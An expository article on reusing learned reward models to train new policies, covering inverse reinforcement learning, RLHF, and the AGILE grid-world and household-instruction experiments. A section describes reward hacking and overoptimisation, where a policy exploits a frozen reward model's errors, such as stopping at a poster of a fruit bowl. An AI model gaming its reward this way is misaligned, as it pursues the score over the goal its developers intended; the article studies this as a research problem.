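# Reusing a learned reward model to train new policies

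## Reward models, policies and the argument for reusing the reward

Reward reuse means training an AI system on a reward model that was trained earlier, with another system or in another setting. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes to score higher next time. The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions, or, in a language model, the part that produces text. A reward model is a learned function that scores states, behaviour or text by how well they meet a goal. Some researchers hold that knowledge of what counts as success carries over to new situations better than knowledge of how to succeed. If they are right, developers can use a reward model to train a new policy after the policy originally paired with it has stopped working.

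*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that receives the command "go to the fruit bowl". A policy for this command has to turn camera images into steps and turns, and the right ones differ from house to house. The reward function can be much simpler. It can be a detector that picks out fruit bowls in the robot's camera view, and the same detector works in every house.

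### Reinforcement learning and the true reward

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability $T(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It describes the dynamics, the rules that fix which state follows from an action: where the walls stand, how far a step carries the robot, how often a wheel slips. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

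$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest value. Suppose the bowl detector gives a reward of 1 when the robot arrives, and the episode then ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, arriving after 10 steps has a value of about 0.90, and arriving after 100 steps has a value of about 0.37. Training therefore favors the shorter route, even though the reward function contains nothing about routes.

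Moving a wall changes the dynamics $T$ but not the reward function $R$. The best policy depends on both, so it may change completely. The formal argument for reuse is that $R$ stays the same when $T$ changes, which is true by construction if a designer writes $R$ by hand. A reward function learned from data need not be independent of the dynamics, and this causes much of the difficulty with reuse.

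Designers learn rewards from data because they can seldom write down the reward they want. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might give a reward of +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This rule has no term for keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, so the designer must add more terms and balance them against one another. A reward model approximates the true reward, which is the measure of success the designers care about.

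### Goal examples, demonstrations and preferences

The simplest data for training a reward model is a set of examples of finished work. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) pair written instructions with states that satisfy them. For instance, many different arrangements of blocks satisfy "build an L-like shape from red blocks". They train a classifier to distinguish these goal states from the states a policy reaches during training, and use its classification as the reward. The examples contain no actions, so nobody has to show how to move the blocks.

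Demonstrations do contain actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour, or, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it, a reward function that explains them. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour; the inverse problem runs the other way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it an exact form in 2000, which Jordan Alexander sets out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Take a policy that chooses action $a_1$ in every state. It is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$, the vector $R$ of rewards for each state satisfies

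$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the long-run value of each state under the demonstrated policy. Multiplying it by the bracket in front compares the states that $a_1$ leads to with those that $a$ leads to. So the condition means that $a_1$ must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

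Many rewards meet this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, so behaviour alone does not determine which reward the demonstrator had in mind. Some of these rewards differ only by reward shaping, extra terms that steer learning without changing the best policy under the original dynamics. The condition also depends on the dynamics, through the matrices $P$, so a reward function that explains behaviour in one house has been tested only in that house.

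Every method needs a further rule for choosing among the candidates. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that are zero in most states and make the demonstrated action much better than the next best one. Maximum entropy methods allow for a demonstrator who sometimes acts imperfectly. Gleave and Toyer in 2022 called a variant of these methods the most popular formulation. In the version that Fu and colleagues describe, a sequence of states and actions $\tau$ with total reward $r(\tau)$ occurs with probability proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}$, so sequences with higher reward are more likely. Training then adjusts the reward function to make the observed demonstrations as probable as possible.

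People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, for example in a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike their own. For such cases Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, show a person two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and ask which is better. The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score, and the scores add up to totals $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

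$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1} + e^{\hat r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparison from 1952, the probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards. A difference of 0 gives even odds, 1 gives 73 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit people's choices. Because people sometimes choose wrongly even when the better clip is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that the answer is random.

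The same formula underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the method behind the first version of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose current edition dates from November 2026, divides it into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. The clips are now two answers to one prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The reward model $r_\theta$ is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and Lambert gives its training loss as

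$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\theta(y_c|x) - r_\theta(y_r|x))}}$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of both answers leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores can rank answers to a given prompt but have no natural zero that would mark an answer as good enough. RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from checking the answer, for example against the known solution to a math problem. Learned reward models remain important for qualities that such checks don't capture, such as style and subtler human preferences.

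Developers can run any of these methods as joint training, in which the reward model keeps learning from the policy's latest behaviour while the policy trains. In Christiano and colleagues' method, the policy produces clips, people compare them, the reward model updates, and the policy trains on the updated scores. A frozen reward model gets no further training while a policy learns from it. The simplest form of reuse uses a frozen reward model, because much of the appeal of reuse is that it needs no new human input.

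### Four ways to reuse a reward model

Suppose a robot has learned to find a bowl in one house, and its developers still have the reward model. If somebody blocks the hallway, the developers can fine-tune the old policy. The robot keeps practising from where it left off, with the same reward model supplying the reward, and learns a detour.

They can also train a new policy in the same house, starting from random parameters. This is a valuable test of the reward model, though it looks pointless as a way to get a working robot. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls the test relearning, which means freezing the reward model, training the new policy on it, and scoring that policy by the true reward. A good policy at the end of joint training does not prove that the reward model is good, since the two influenced each other throughout. The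 paper argues that if the reward model works only for the policy that trained beside it, the method has not learned a reward function and has only learned a policy indirectly.

A third possibility is to train a policy under changed dynamics, such as in a house with different walls or a robot with a damaged leg. Developers can also use the reward model to train a different model, with another architecture, a stronger learning algorithm or, for language models, another base model. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, count this among the advantages of keeping the reward separate, because developers can plug a more capable agent into the same setup as learning algorithms improve.

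The alternative to all of these is policy transfer, which means running an already trained policy in the new setting without further training. This takes almost no extra work, but the policy must handle the new setting on the first attempt. In the fruit bowl example, it must interpret the command and plan a route through rooms it was not trained in.

### From Ng and Russell to reward modelling

The claim that rewards carry over better than policies dates from the start of inverse reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi credit it to Russell, who introduced the field in 1998, and explain it using small changes in the environment. If the dynamics become slightly noisier, the reward function is unaffected, but a learned policy is likely to become unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. If the new environment contains extra states, the reward function probably only needs to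 be extended to cover them, while the policy may have to be discarded.

Two years later Ng and Russell stated the claim in the form that others now repeat. The Gradient quotes them as calling the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The bowl detector illustrates this, since a single rule replaces a separate table of moves for every floor plan. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list nearly the same sentence under the heading "Presupposition". The heading fits because the sentence is a reason for wanting to recover rewards, not a finding about rewards that anyone has recovered. The noise example likewise concerns the true reward function, which by definition does not change when the wheels begin to slip.

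By 2018, the reward functions proposed for reuse were neural networks. Bahdanau and colleagues proposed reusing such a network to train or fine-tune policies, on the intuition that knowledge of what to do generalises more strongly than knowledge of how to do it. Leike and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind, based a research programme on the same division. To get AI systems to act as their users intend, they proposed learning "what to achieve" from human feedback and "how to achieve it" by reinforcement learning. They assumed that machines can learn users' intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

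The paper offers an analogy from computer science for its second assumption. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The paper notes an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is about as hard as giving it. It is more cautious about reuse, saying that generalising learned reward functions "might be easier than generalizing behavior", and describes this as analogous to the assumption about evaluation.

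The analogy is looser than it looks. Judging a task may take less effort than doing it, but it doesn't follow that a learned judge will stay accurate in new situations. The program that checks round trips never mistakes a bad trip for a good one, whereas a reward model is an approximation fitted to a finite set of examples. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the same paper. They note that both the policy and the reward model can fail on inputs unlike their training data, and judge the problem "more severe for the reward model". Fine-tuning can sometimes repair a broken policy if the reward model is intact, but a broken reward model has no comparable remedy except more human feedback.

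### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument for reuse needs four premises:

1. A model can learn what counts as done apart from how to do it.
2. When the body, the layout or the dynamics change, what counts as done usually stays the same, and how to do it does not.
3. Developers can train a new policy in the new setting at acceptable cost.
4. The reward model stays right on whatever the new policy does, including behaviour that training favours precisely because it scores highly.

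If all four premises hold, a policy trained on the old reward model will do the task in the new setting. Premises 2 and 3 are assumptions about the world (tasks, places, machines and budgets). Premise 4 is an assumption about the learned model, and premise 1 is partly about the world and partly about the model.

Premise 1 assumes that the task has a goal that a reward function can express. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which score the current state and action and keep no memory of earlier ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks, in some environments, no Markov reward brings about the intended behaviour. For example, a detector that sees only the current camera image cannot correctly reward "Go to the fruit bowl, but ring the doorbell first", because the image does not show whether the bell has rung. The premise also concerns what the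 model learned in training. If the bowl stood on the kitchen table in every training house, the network may have learned to recognise kitchen tables rather than fruit bowls.

Premise 2 is the most secure of the four, though it does say "usually". In a house with a sleeping baby, arriving quietly may be part of the task. The greater danger is assuming that a learned model of the goal stays right because the goal stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that nobody can guarantee that a reward inferred from behaviour under one set of dynamics will be accurate under another, even when the two are almost identical. The reason is the ambiguity that Ng and Russell noticed. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour under the old dynamics, and some of them favour quite different behaviour under the new ones. This result covers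 the worst case, so transfer may still work well in practice, but we can't conclude that a change in the setting is harmless just because it is small.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook because the argument compares the information in a reward model with the information in a policy and leaves out the demands of the new training. Fu and colleagues, who favour rewards over policies, concede that a policy may be the better choice where time or safety prevents training in the new environment. A robot that learns by trial and error in a real kitchen can break itself or hurt someone. Language models pose no such physical danger, but *PoEM* (2026) proposes a way to predict the results of reinforcement learning without running it, because this kind of training takes a great deal of computation, is sometimes unstable, and has to start again whenever the reward model changes. Training may also fail even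 with a perfect reward model. A bowl detector gives no reward until the robot reaches the bowl, so a robot that never reaches it by chance has nothing to learn from. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward that developers supply and the reward that the finished policy appears to pursue.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the weakest support. The learned reward can be written as $\hat r(s) = r(s) + \varepsilon(s)$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. Training pushes the policy towards states where the sum is large, either because $r$ is large, as intended, or because $\varepsilon$ is. Since training uses only the sum, it will tend to find states that the reward model overrates whenever these are easier to reach than states where the true reward is high.

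Suppose the bowl detector is right on 99.9 per cent of the camera views produced by the old policy, but mistakes a poster of a fruit bowl in the new house for a real bowl. The poster is 2 steps from the front door and the real bowl is 20. With the rewards and discount factor used above, walking to the bowl is worth about 0.82 and walking to the poster about 0.98. The policy with the highest score therefore stops at the poster and earns a true reward of zero. The detector's high accuracy does not prevent this, because the new policy produces different views from those on which the accuracy was measured.

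Such behaviour is called reward hacking, which means raising the score from a reward function in ways that do not serve the intended goal. A related fault, overoptimisation, is optimising a reward model past the point where the true reward starts to fall. In joint training, views of the poster would soon appear in the training data, and the reward model could learn to reject them. Leike and colleagues point out that when the reward model is frozen, nothing corrects the loopholes that the policy discovers.

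The four ways of reusing a reward model depend on these premises to different degrees. Fine-tuning begins from behaviour close to what the reward model saw in training, which makes premise 4 easier to satisfy, at least at first. A fresh policy begins with random behaviour and may pass through states that the earlier policy had stopped visiting. If it is trained in the original setting, the goal and the dynamics are unchanged, so if it scores well on the reward model but badly on the true reward, the reward model is at fault. Changing the dynamics tests premises 2 and 4 together, which makes a failure harder to diagnose. Using the reward model to train a more capable system may make premise 3 easier to meet but premise 4 harder, since Leike and colleagues expect agents that perform better to be more likely to produce surprising, unintended behaviour.

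## A grid world in which some blocks became immovable

In 2018 Bahdanau and colleagues ran a small test of the argument for reuse. Using their method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), they trained a policy and a reward model together in a simulated grid. They then made some of the blocks immovable and trained the policy further with the reward model frozen. They expected that "knowledge about how instructions define goals should generalize more strongly" than knowledge of behaviour.

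The grid is five cells by five. It contains circles, triangles and squares in red, green or blue, and the policy controls a cursor that moves one cell at a time and can pick up a block and drop it elsewhere. In the main task, each instruction asks for a spatial relation, such as a red circle north of a blue square. A formal grammar generates 990 of these instructions. "North of" could mean several things, so Bahdanau and colleagues defined it as "in the cell immediately above", and AGILE has to infer this meaning from example goal states. The researchers also wrote a program that checks whether a state satisfies an instruction. They use its output as the true reward when measuring success, but never to train AGILE.

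### Training the policy and the reward model together

The classifier that serves as AGILE's reward model is called a discriminator. Its input is an instruction $c$ and a picture of the grid $s$. Its output $D(c,s)$, between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that the picture shows a goal state for that instruction. Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw an instruction and a random starting arrangement of blocks.
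2. Run the policy for 30 steps and store each state it reaches, with the instruction, in a memory of recent experience.
3. Assemble a batch of 256 examples for the discriminator. Half are positives, which pair an instruction with an example goal state, and half are negatives from the memory.
4. Adjust the discriminator to raise its output on the positives and lower it on the negatives.
5. Give the policy a reward of 1 for every step at which $D(c,s)$ exceeds 0.5, and 0 for every other step, and update it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

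The discriminator's loss, with $\mathcal{B}$ for the memory and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of goal examples $g$, is

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[-\log(1 - D(c,s))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log D(c,g)\right]$$

Confident mistakes cost the most. On a negative example, an output of 0.1 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and an output of 0.9 adds about 2.30. The policy maximises

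$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,[D(c,s_t) > 0.5]\right] + \alpha H(\pi)$$

where the inner bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and $\alpha H(\pi)$ is a small bonus for keeping actions varied. A state with an output of 0.51 pays as much as one with 0.99, so the policy gains nothing by driving an already accepted state to a more extreme score. It does gain by staying in a goal state, because the reward arrives at every step.

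### Why a good policy spoils the negative examples

Early in training the policy wanders, so nearly every state in the memory is a real failure. Later, a policy may finish its task in 7 steps and stay at the goal for the remaining 23. All 23 goal states then enter the memory as negatives, and the loss pushes the discriminator to reject states it should accept.

If a share $f$ of the negatives are really goal states that look just like the examples in $\mathcal{D}$, the output that minimises the loss on such a state is $1/(1+f)$. This is 0.91 when $f$ is 10 per cent, but 0.57 when $f$ is 75 per cent, barely above the threshold of 0.5. If the policy also has some harmless habit that is rare in the examples, such as leaving the cursor in one corner, the output can fall below the threshold, and the reward for success then disappears.

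As a remedy, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the states in the memory by the discriminator's output, discard the highest, and use only the rest as negatives. They call the share they keep the anticipated negative rate, and got their best results at 25 per cent, which means discarding the top three quarters. With higher rates, training progressed faster at first but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps.

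With this remedy, some errors that a policy could exploit go uncorrected, because ranking by score cannot separate real goal states from states that the discriminator overrates. Near misses, such as a red circle diagonally above a blue square, also tend to score highly, although they are the most informative negatives. In the first 20 million steps, 20 to 50 per cent of the discriminator's rewards were false positives, depending on the rate. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these early false positives helped by giving the policy easier targets.

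Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, including Bahdanau, later measured how much harm the mislabelled successes do in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020). They used BabyAI, another grid world with written instructions, and a discriminator that scores whole episodes. On a task of walking to a named object, with about 2,000 demonstrations, ordinary training produced a policy that succeeded 52.3 per cent of the time. When they used the true reward only to remove successful episodes from the negatives, success rose to 99.5 per cent.

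Developers who lack the true reward need another way to clean the negatives. Żołna and colleagues pair the policy's episodes with the wrong instruction, because a successful trip to the yellow key is almost always a failure at "go to the red ball". With a second discriminator that detects unfinished demonstrations, this gave 98.9 per cent. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture, and let $L_0$ be the average loss from labelling every example in a set as a failure. Then

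$$(1-\eta)\,L_0(\text{failures}) = L_0(\text{policy's states}) - \eta\, L_0(\text{expert's states})$$

The right-hand side contains only quantities that developers can compute without sorting the policy's states, given an estimate of $\eta$.

Training a reward model without any of the policy's behaviour brings back the danger of reward hacking. Żołna and colleagues tried a discriminator whose negative examples were expert demonstrations paired with wrong instructions, so developers could train it before any policy existed. On the hardest task, placing one object next to another, it beat ordinary training when demonstrations were scarce. With the full set of demonstrations, however, it achieved 53.1 per cent success, against 94.9 per cent for ordinary training, apparently because the policy exploited the discriminator's errors. Adding the detector for unfinished demonstrations raised success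 to 99.6 per cent. How well such a reward model works can therefore depend on which mistakes its fixed examples rule out.

### How AGILE differs from GAIL

AGILE adapts an earlier method, GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, designed for copying an expert. GAIL's discriminator scores a state together with the action taken in it, and so needs demonstrations that record actions. Training looks for a balance point of

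$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{learner}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,a)\right)\right] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where the last term favours varied actions, as in AGILE. The discriminator changes to increase this expression and the policy changes to decrease it. In this version a high output marks the learner's behaviour, the reverse of AGILE. Other accounts, such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), label the expert's pairs 1 and the learner's 0, as AGILE does with its goal examples and the policy's states.

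A discriminator that scores actions learns how the expert reached the goal as well as what the goal is. If the expert always carried the red square to the circle, a GAIL discriminator learns to favour picking up the red square. Once the square can no longer be moved, the discriminator rewards a useless action. AGILE's discriminator receives only the state, and a finished arrangement looks the same whichever block the cursor carried.

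GAIL's reward also tends to become less informative as training succeeds. If the policy comes to produce the same states and actions as the expert, at the same rates, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for all of them, so a new policy could learn nothing from it. This does not matter for Ho and Ermon's purposes, because they wanted a policy directly and questioned the need to recover a cost function at all. Xu and Denil likewise note that GAIL's reward is meant for imitation, not for recovering the true reward. By contrast, if AGILE's discarding rule removes enough of the successes, its classifier still separates finished arrangements from unfinished ones, which makes it worth keeping to train new policies.

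### Performance before the change

With the 25 per cent rate, the AGILE policy succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes. A policy trained on the true reward, and also trained to predict upcoming rewards, reached 99.9 per cent. The discriminator's agreement with the checking program also peaked at 99.5 per cent. Reaching the best performance took about 130,000 goal examples, which is a lot for such a small world, although 8,000 were enough for success in somewhat more than half of episodes.

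Bahdanau and colleagues also withheld 10 per cent of the instructions from training, and the trained system did as well on these as on the rest, so it had not simply memorised instructions. But the new instructions recombined familiar words, and the networks were well suited to this because they were assembled from one module per word ("red", "circle", "north") according to the structure of the instruction. The test also does not show that the reward model generalises better than the policy, since the policy had no practice on the withheld instructions either and carried them out as reliably as the others.

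A second task came closer to the intended use of AGILE, because nobody wrote a program to check success. Its 36 instructions named arrangements such as a line, a circle or a snake. Together they had about 390 million correct goal states, of which the discriminator saw 100,000. People judged the final states of 200 episodes and found the right arrangement in 58 per cent of them. The figure was 92 per cent with four blocks in the grid and 24 per cent with eight. Bahdanau and colleagues observed that the policy usually moved towards the right shape but could not recover when blocks of the other colour stood in its way. This suggests that the policy had not learned enough about getting around obstacles, but without a true reward nobody can say how many of the failures came from the discriminator.

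### Fine-tuning after the red squares stopped moving

To test reuse, Bahdanau and colleagues returned to the spatial relations, trained the policy and the reward model as usual, and then made every red square immovable. Before the change, the agent could follow an instruction to put a green circle north of a red square by moving either object. Afterwards, it had to move the circle. The goal stayed the same, and so did the appearance of a state that satisfies it.

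The old policy's success rate fell from 98 to 52 per cent on instructions that mention a red square. Bahdanau and colleagues then froze the reward model and continued training the policy on these instructions in the altered grid, with the frozen model as its only source of reward. Success rose to 69.3 per cent. The checking program determines success, so this is a gain in the true reward, not just in the reward model's score. Fine-tuning recovered 17.3 of the 46 percentage points lost.

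Bahdanau and colleagues conclude that knowledge of what to do "generalizes better to new environments" than knowledge of how to do it. The results support a narrower claim that the frozen reward model still gave useful guidance after the change. The comparison between 52 and 69.3 per cent is uneven because the policy trained with the reused reward model practised in the new setting, while the transferred policy did not.

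The policy was even harder to transfer because it chose each action from the current picture alone, with no memory of earlier steps. When it tried and failed to pick up a red square, the picture stayed the same, so the policy was just as likely to try again. A policy with memory could have detected the failure and carried the other block instead. Transfer was easier for the reward model because an immovable square looks like any other, so the model was still classifying the same kinds of picture as before.

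A defender of reuse can reply that a reward model is valuable because it makes practice useful. A policy alone cannot tell good attempts from bad ones, so it needs a reward to learn from practice, and the saved reward model supplies one without human labour. This is a good reason to keep reward models, but it concerns what they let developers do, and it would hold even if the two kinds of knowledge generalised equally well. There is some evidence on generalisation from settings in which the policy gets no further training. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that, for language models that carry out tasks, fine-tuning a reward model to guide the policy was more robust than fine-tuning the policy itself. Their reward model steers a search during the task, which avoids further policy training but adds computation to each task.

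Two further runs, neither described in the paper's text or appendices, would have made the grid experiment easier to interpret. The first is to train a new policy from scratch in the altered grid, using the frozen reward model. If it matched the fine-tuned policy, the reward model would be enough to train the task without the old policy. If it failed, the gain probably depended on the old policy's skills, or on its tendency to stay near states that the reward model scored correctly. The second is to continue training the policy and reward model together after the change. This needed no new human input, because the saved goal examples were still valid and the policy would have supplied new negatives. Any advantage over the frozen model would show how much performance was lost by freezing it.

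The most useful of the three is to fine-tune the old policy on the true reward, which the checking program could have provided. This would show how much success was attainable in the altered grid, and so whether 69.3 per cent is a good result. Bahdanau and colleagues write that the instructions remain possible "in almost all cases", but their description of the grid suggests that fewer are. If a red square is stuck in the top row, there is no cell above it for the green circle. Blocks start in random cells, so this happens in 5 cases out of 25, and the other three directions have the same problem at the other edges. A few instructions are unaffected, such as those that only require the cursor to be on the square, and sometimes a second red square can be used instead. On this estimate, even a perfect policy would succeed only a little more than 80 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning regained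 about three fifths of the recoverable success. If a run on the true reward had instead reached 95 per cent, the 26-point gap would suggest a fault in the frozen reward model, or in the way its rewards guided the policy's search for new solutions.

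## Household instructions in unfamiliar houses

Fu and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison than the grid experiment, which changed one rule in an otherwise familiar world. They trained a reward model and a policy on the same household commands, using nearly the same neural network for both, and tested them in simulated houses that were not used in training. A planner with full information about each house used the reward model to complete 36.4 per cent of the tasks. The policy completed 8.5 per cent, and an ordinary learning algorithm using the same reward model completed only 8.0 per cent.

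### The tasks and the test houses

The houses come from SUNCG, a collection of simulated 3D homes. Each floor is a grid, and the agent can step forward one cell, turn left, turn right, or interact with an object, which means picking it up from within a metre or putting it down. It has 30 steps to finish each task. The 1,413 tasks cover 76 house layouts and 14 objects. In 697 navigation tasks the agent must reach a room or an object ("go to X"), and in 716 pick-and-place tasks it must carry an object somewhere ("move X to Y"). The commands never include directions such as "walk down the hall", because these would give the agent part of the plan.

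At each position, the reward model and the policy receive four small images, one for each compass direction. Each pixel gives the type of object instead of a colour, which makes a bed or a cup much easier to recognise, so ordinary camera images would be a harder test.

Training uses 1,004 of the tasks. One test set has 236 tasks in the training houses, with new combinations of objects and places. The other has 173 tasks in new houses with familiar objects.

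### Fitting the reward to demonstrations

For each training task, Fu and colleagues draw 10 demonstrations from the optimal policy and fit the reward by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. For a task with command $L$, the gradient that updates the reward model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \sum_{s,a}\left(\rho^{d}(s,a) - \rho^{*}_{\theta}(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(o(s),a,L)$$

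$\rho^{d}(s,a)$ is how often the demonstrations take action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho^{*}_{\theta}(s,a)$ is how often the optimal policy for the current reward does. The last factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the reward for that action, given the images $o(s)$. Suppose 30 per cent of the steps in the demonstrations are beside the cup, compared with 10 per cent under the current optimal policy. The difference is positive, so the update raises the reward there. The update lowers the reward in a corridor where the policy takes a larger share of its steps than the demonstrations do. Learning stops when the two sets of frequencies match.

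Calculating $\rho^{*}_{\theta}$ requires solving the task again after every update. Fu and colleagues solve it exactly with Q-iteration, which uses the known dynamics to compute the long-run value of every action in every state. Training therefore requires a complete map of each house. The finished reward model takes only the images, the action and the command as input, so it can also score behaviour in a house that nobody has mapped.

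All the houses share one reward function. This should reduce the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, because a reward that explains the demonstrations in only one floor plan will tend to fail in the others.

### Success with an exact planner

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. The cloned policy learned through supervised training to reproduce the optimal policy's action probabilities. The regression in the last row uses the same kind of reward network but trains it directly on the true reward, which developers would not have in practice. For the learned reward and the regression, Q-iteration computed the best policy in each test house.

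| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, known houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned optimal policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with an exact solver | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| Learned reward | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Regression on the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The cloned policy failed most of its training tasks, so its deficit in new houses cannot all be due to poor transfer. Navigation tasks allow a fairer comparison because the two methods had similar success rates in training, 61.6 per cent for the policy and 69.7 per cent for the learned reward. In new houses, those rates fell to 17.2 and 39.4 per cent. The policy kept just over a quarter of its training success and the learned reward kept more than half, which is evidence that the reward transferred better.

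The network's design probably widened the gap. Fu and colleagues chose it by comparing designs for the reward model, then used it for the policy as well, adding only the agent's orientation and whether it was holding an object as inputs. The network processes the four images identically, keeps the strongest response to each visual feature, and adds the results together, so swapping the north and south images leaves the sum unchanged. This hardly matters for a reward model, which has to detect that the cup is close, but a policy has to choose which way to turn, and the sum does not contain that information. In a training house, the policy could still recognise a spot from the objects around it and repeat the right move, but this would not help in a new house. Fu and colleagues instead explain the gap by saying that commands naming only a goal require the policy to learn a mapping from language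 to house layouts. Either way, 8.5 per cent may be well below what a policy with a more suitable network would achieve.

AGILE's score needs similar caution, because its training relied on a sampling-based algorithm instead of an exact solver and it never completed a pick-and-place task. GAIL with an exact solver is a more informative comparison. It matched the learned reward on the training tasks, at 66.9 per cent, but fell 8 points behind in new houses. Training success alone would therefore have given developers no reason to prefer one reward function to the other.

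Even with exact planning, the learned reward was far from perfect. Common errors were misidentifying objects or places and rewarding the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. Some commands were also ambiguous, for example when a house contained two beds. The regression still reached 65.7 per cent despite the same ambiguity, so much of the shortfall came from having to infer the reward from demonstrations.

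### The same reward with an ordinary learning algorithm

An agent in an unmapped house cannot use Q-iteration, so Fu and colleagues also trained policies with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. DQN usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one.

| Reward and method of optimisation | Training tasks | New houses |
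|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, exact planner | 66.9 | 36.4 |
| Learned reward, DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.9 |
| Learned reward, DQN alone | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Regression, exact planner | 86.1 | 65.7 |
| Regression, DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| Regression, DQN alone | 7.5 | 9.2 |

DQN did just as badly in the training houses, so unfamiliar houses cannot explain the collapse. It also failed with the much more accurate regression, so errors in the learned reward cannot explain all of it. The agent rarely reached the goal by chance. If only one sequence of 10 actions led there, random choices among the four actions would find it about once in a million attempts. The houses offer more than one route, but Fu and colleagues still describe a random policy's probability of receiving a reward as tiny.

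During training, the agent also received a shaping reward of $\gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$ to help it explore, where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. Suppose the reward for finishing is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A step along the shortest route adds nothing, while a step that makes the remaining route longer brings a penalty of up to about 0.2, so the agent learns at once that it has gone the wrong way. But computing $V^*$ requires knowing the environment's dynamics, so this help would not be available in an unmapped house.

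With shaping, the regression recovered to 57.5 per cent in new houses, close to its result with exact planning, but the reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning reached only 14.9 per cent. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. Inverse reinforcement learning does little to remove small variations in the reward if a large reward at the goal already determines the best route. A learner that never reaches the goal receives only these variations and settles where they happen to be highest. Variations of about 0.2 could also hide the signal from the shaping term.

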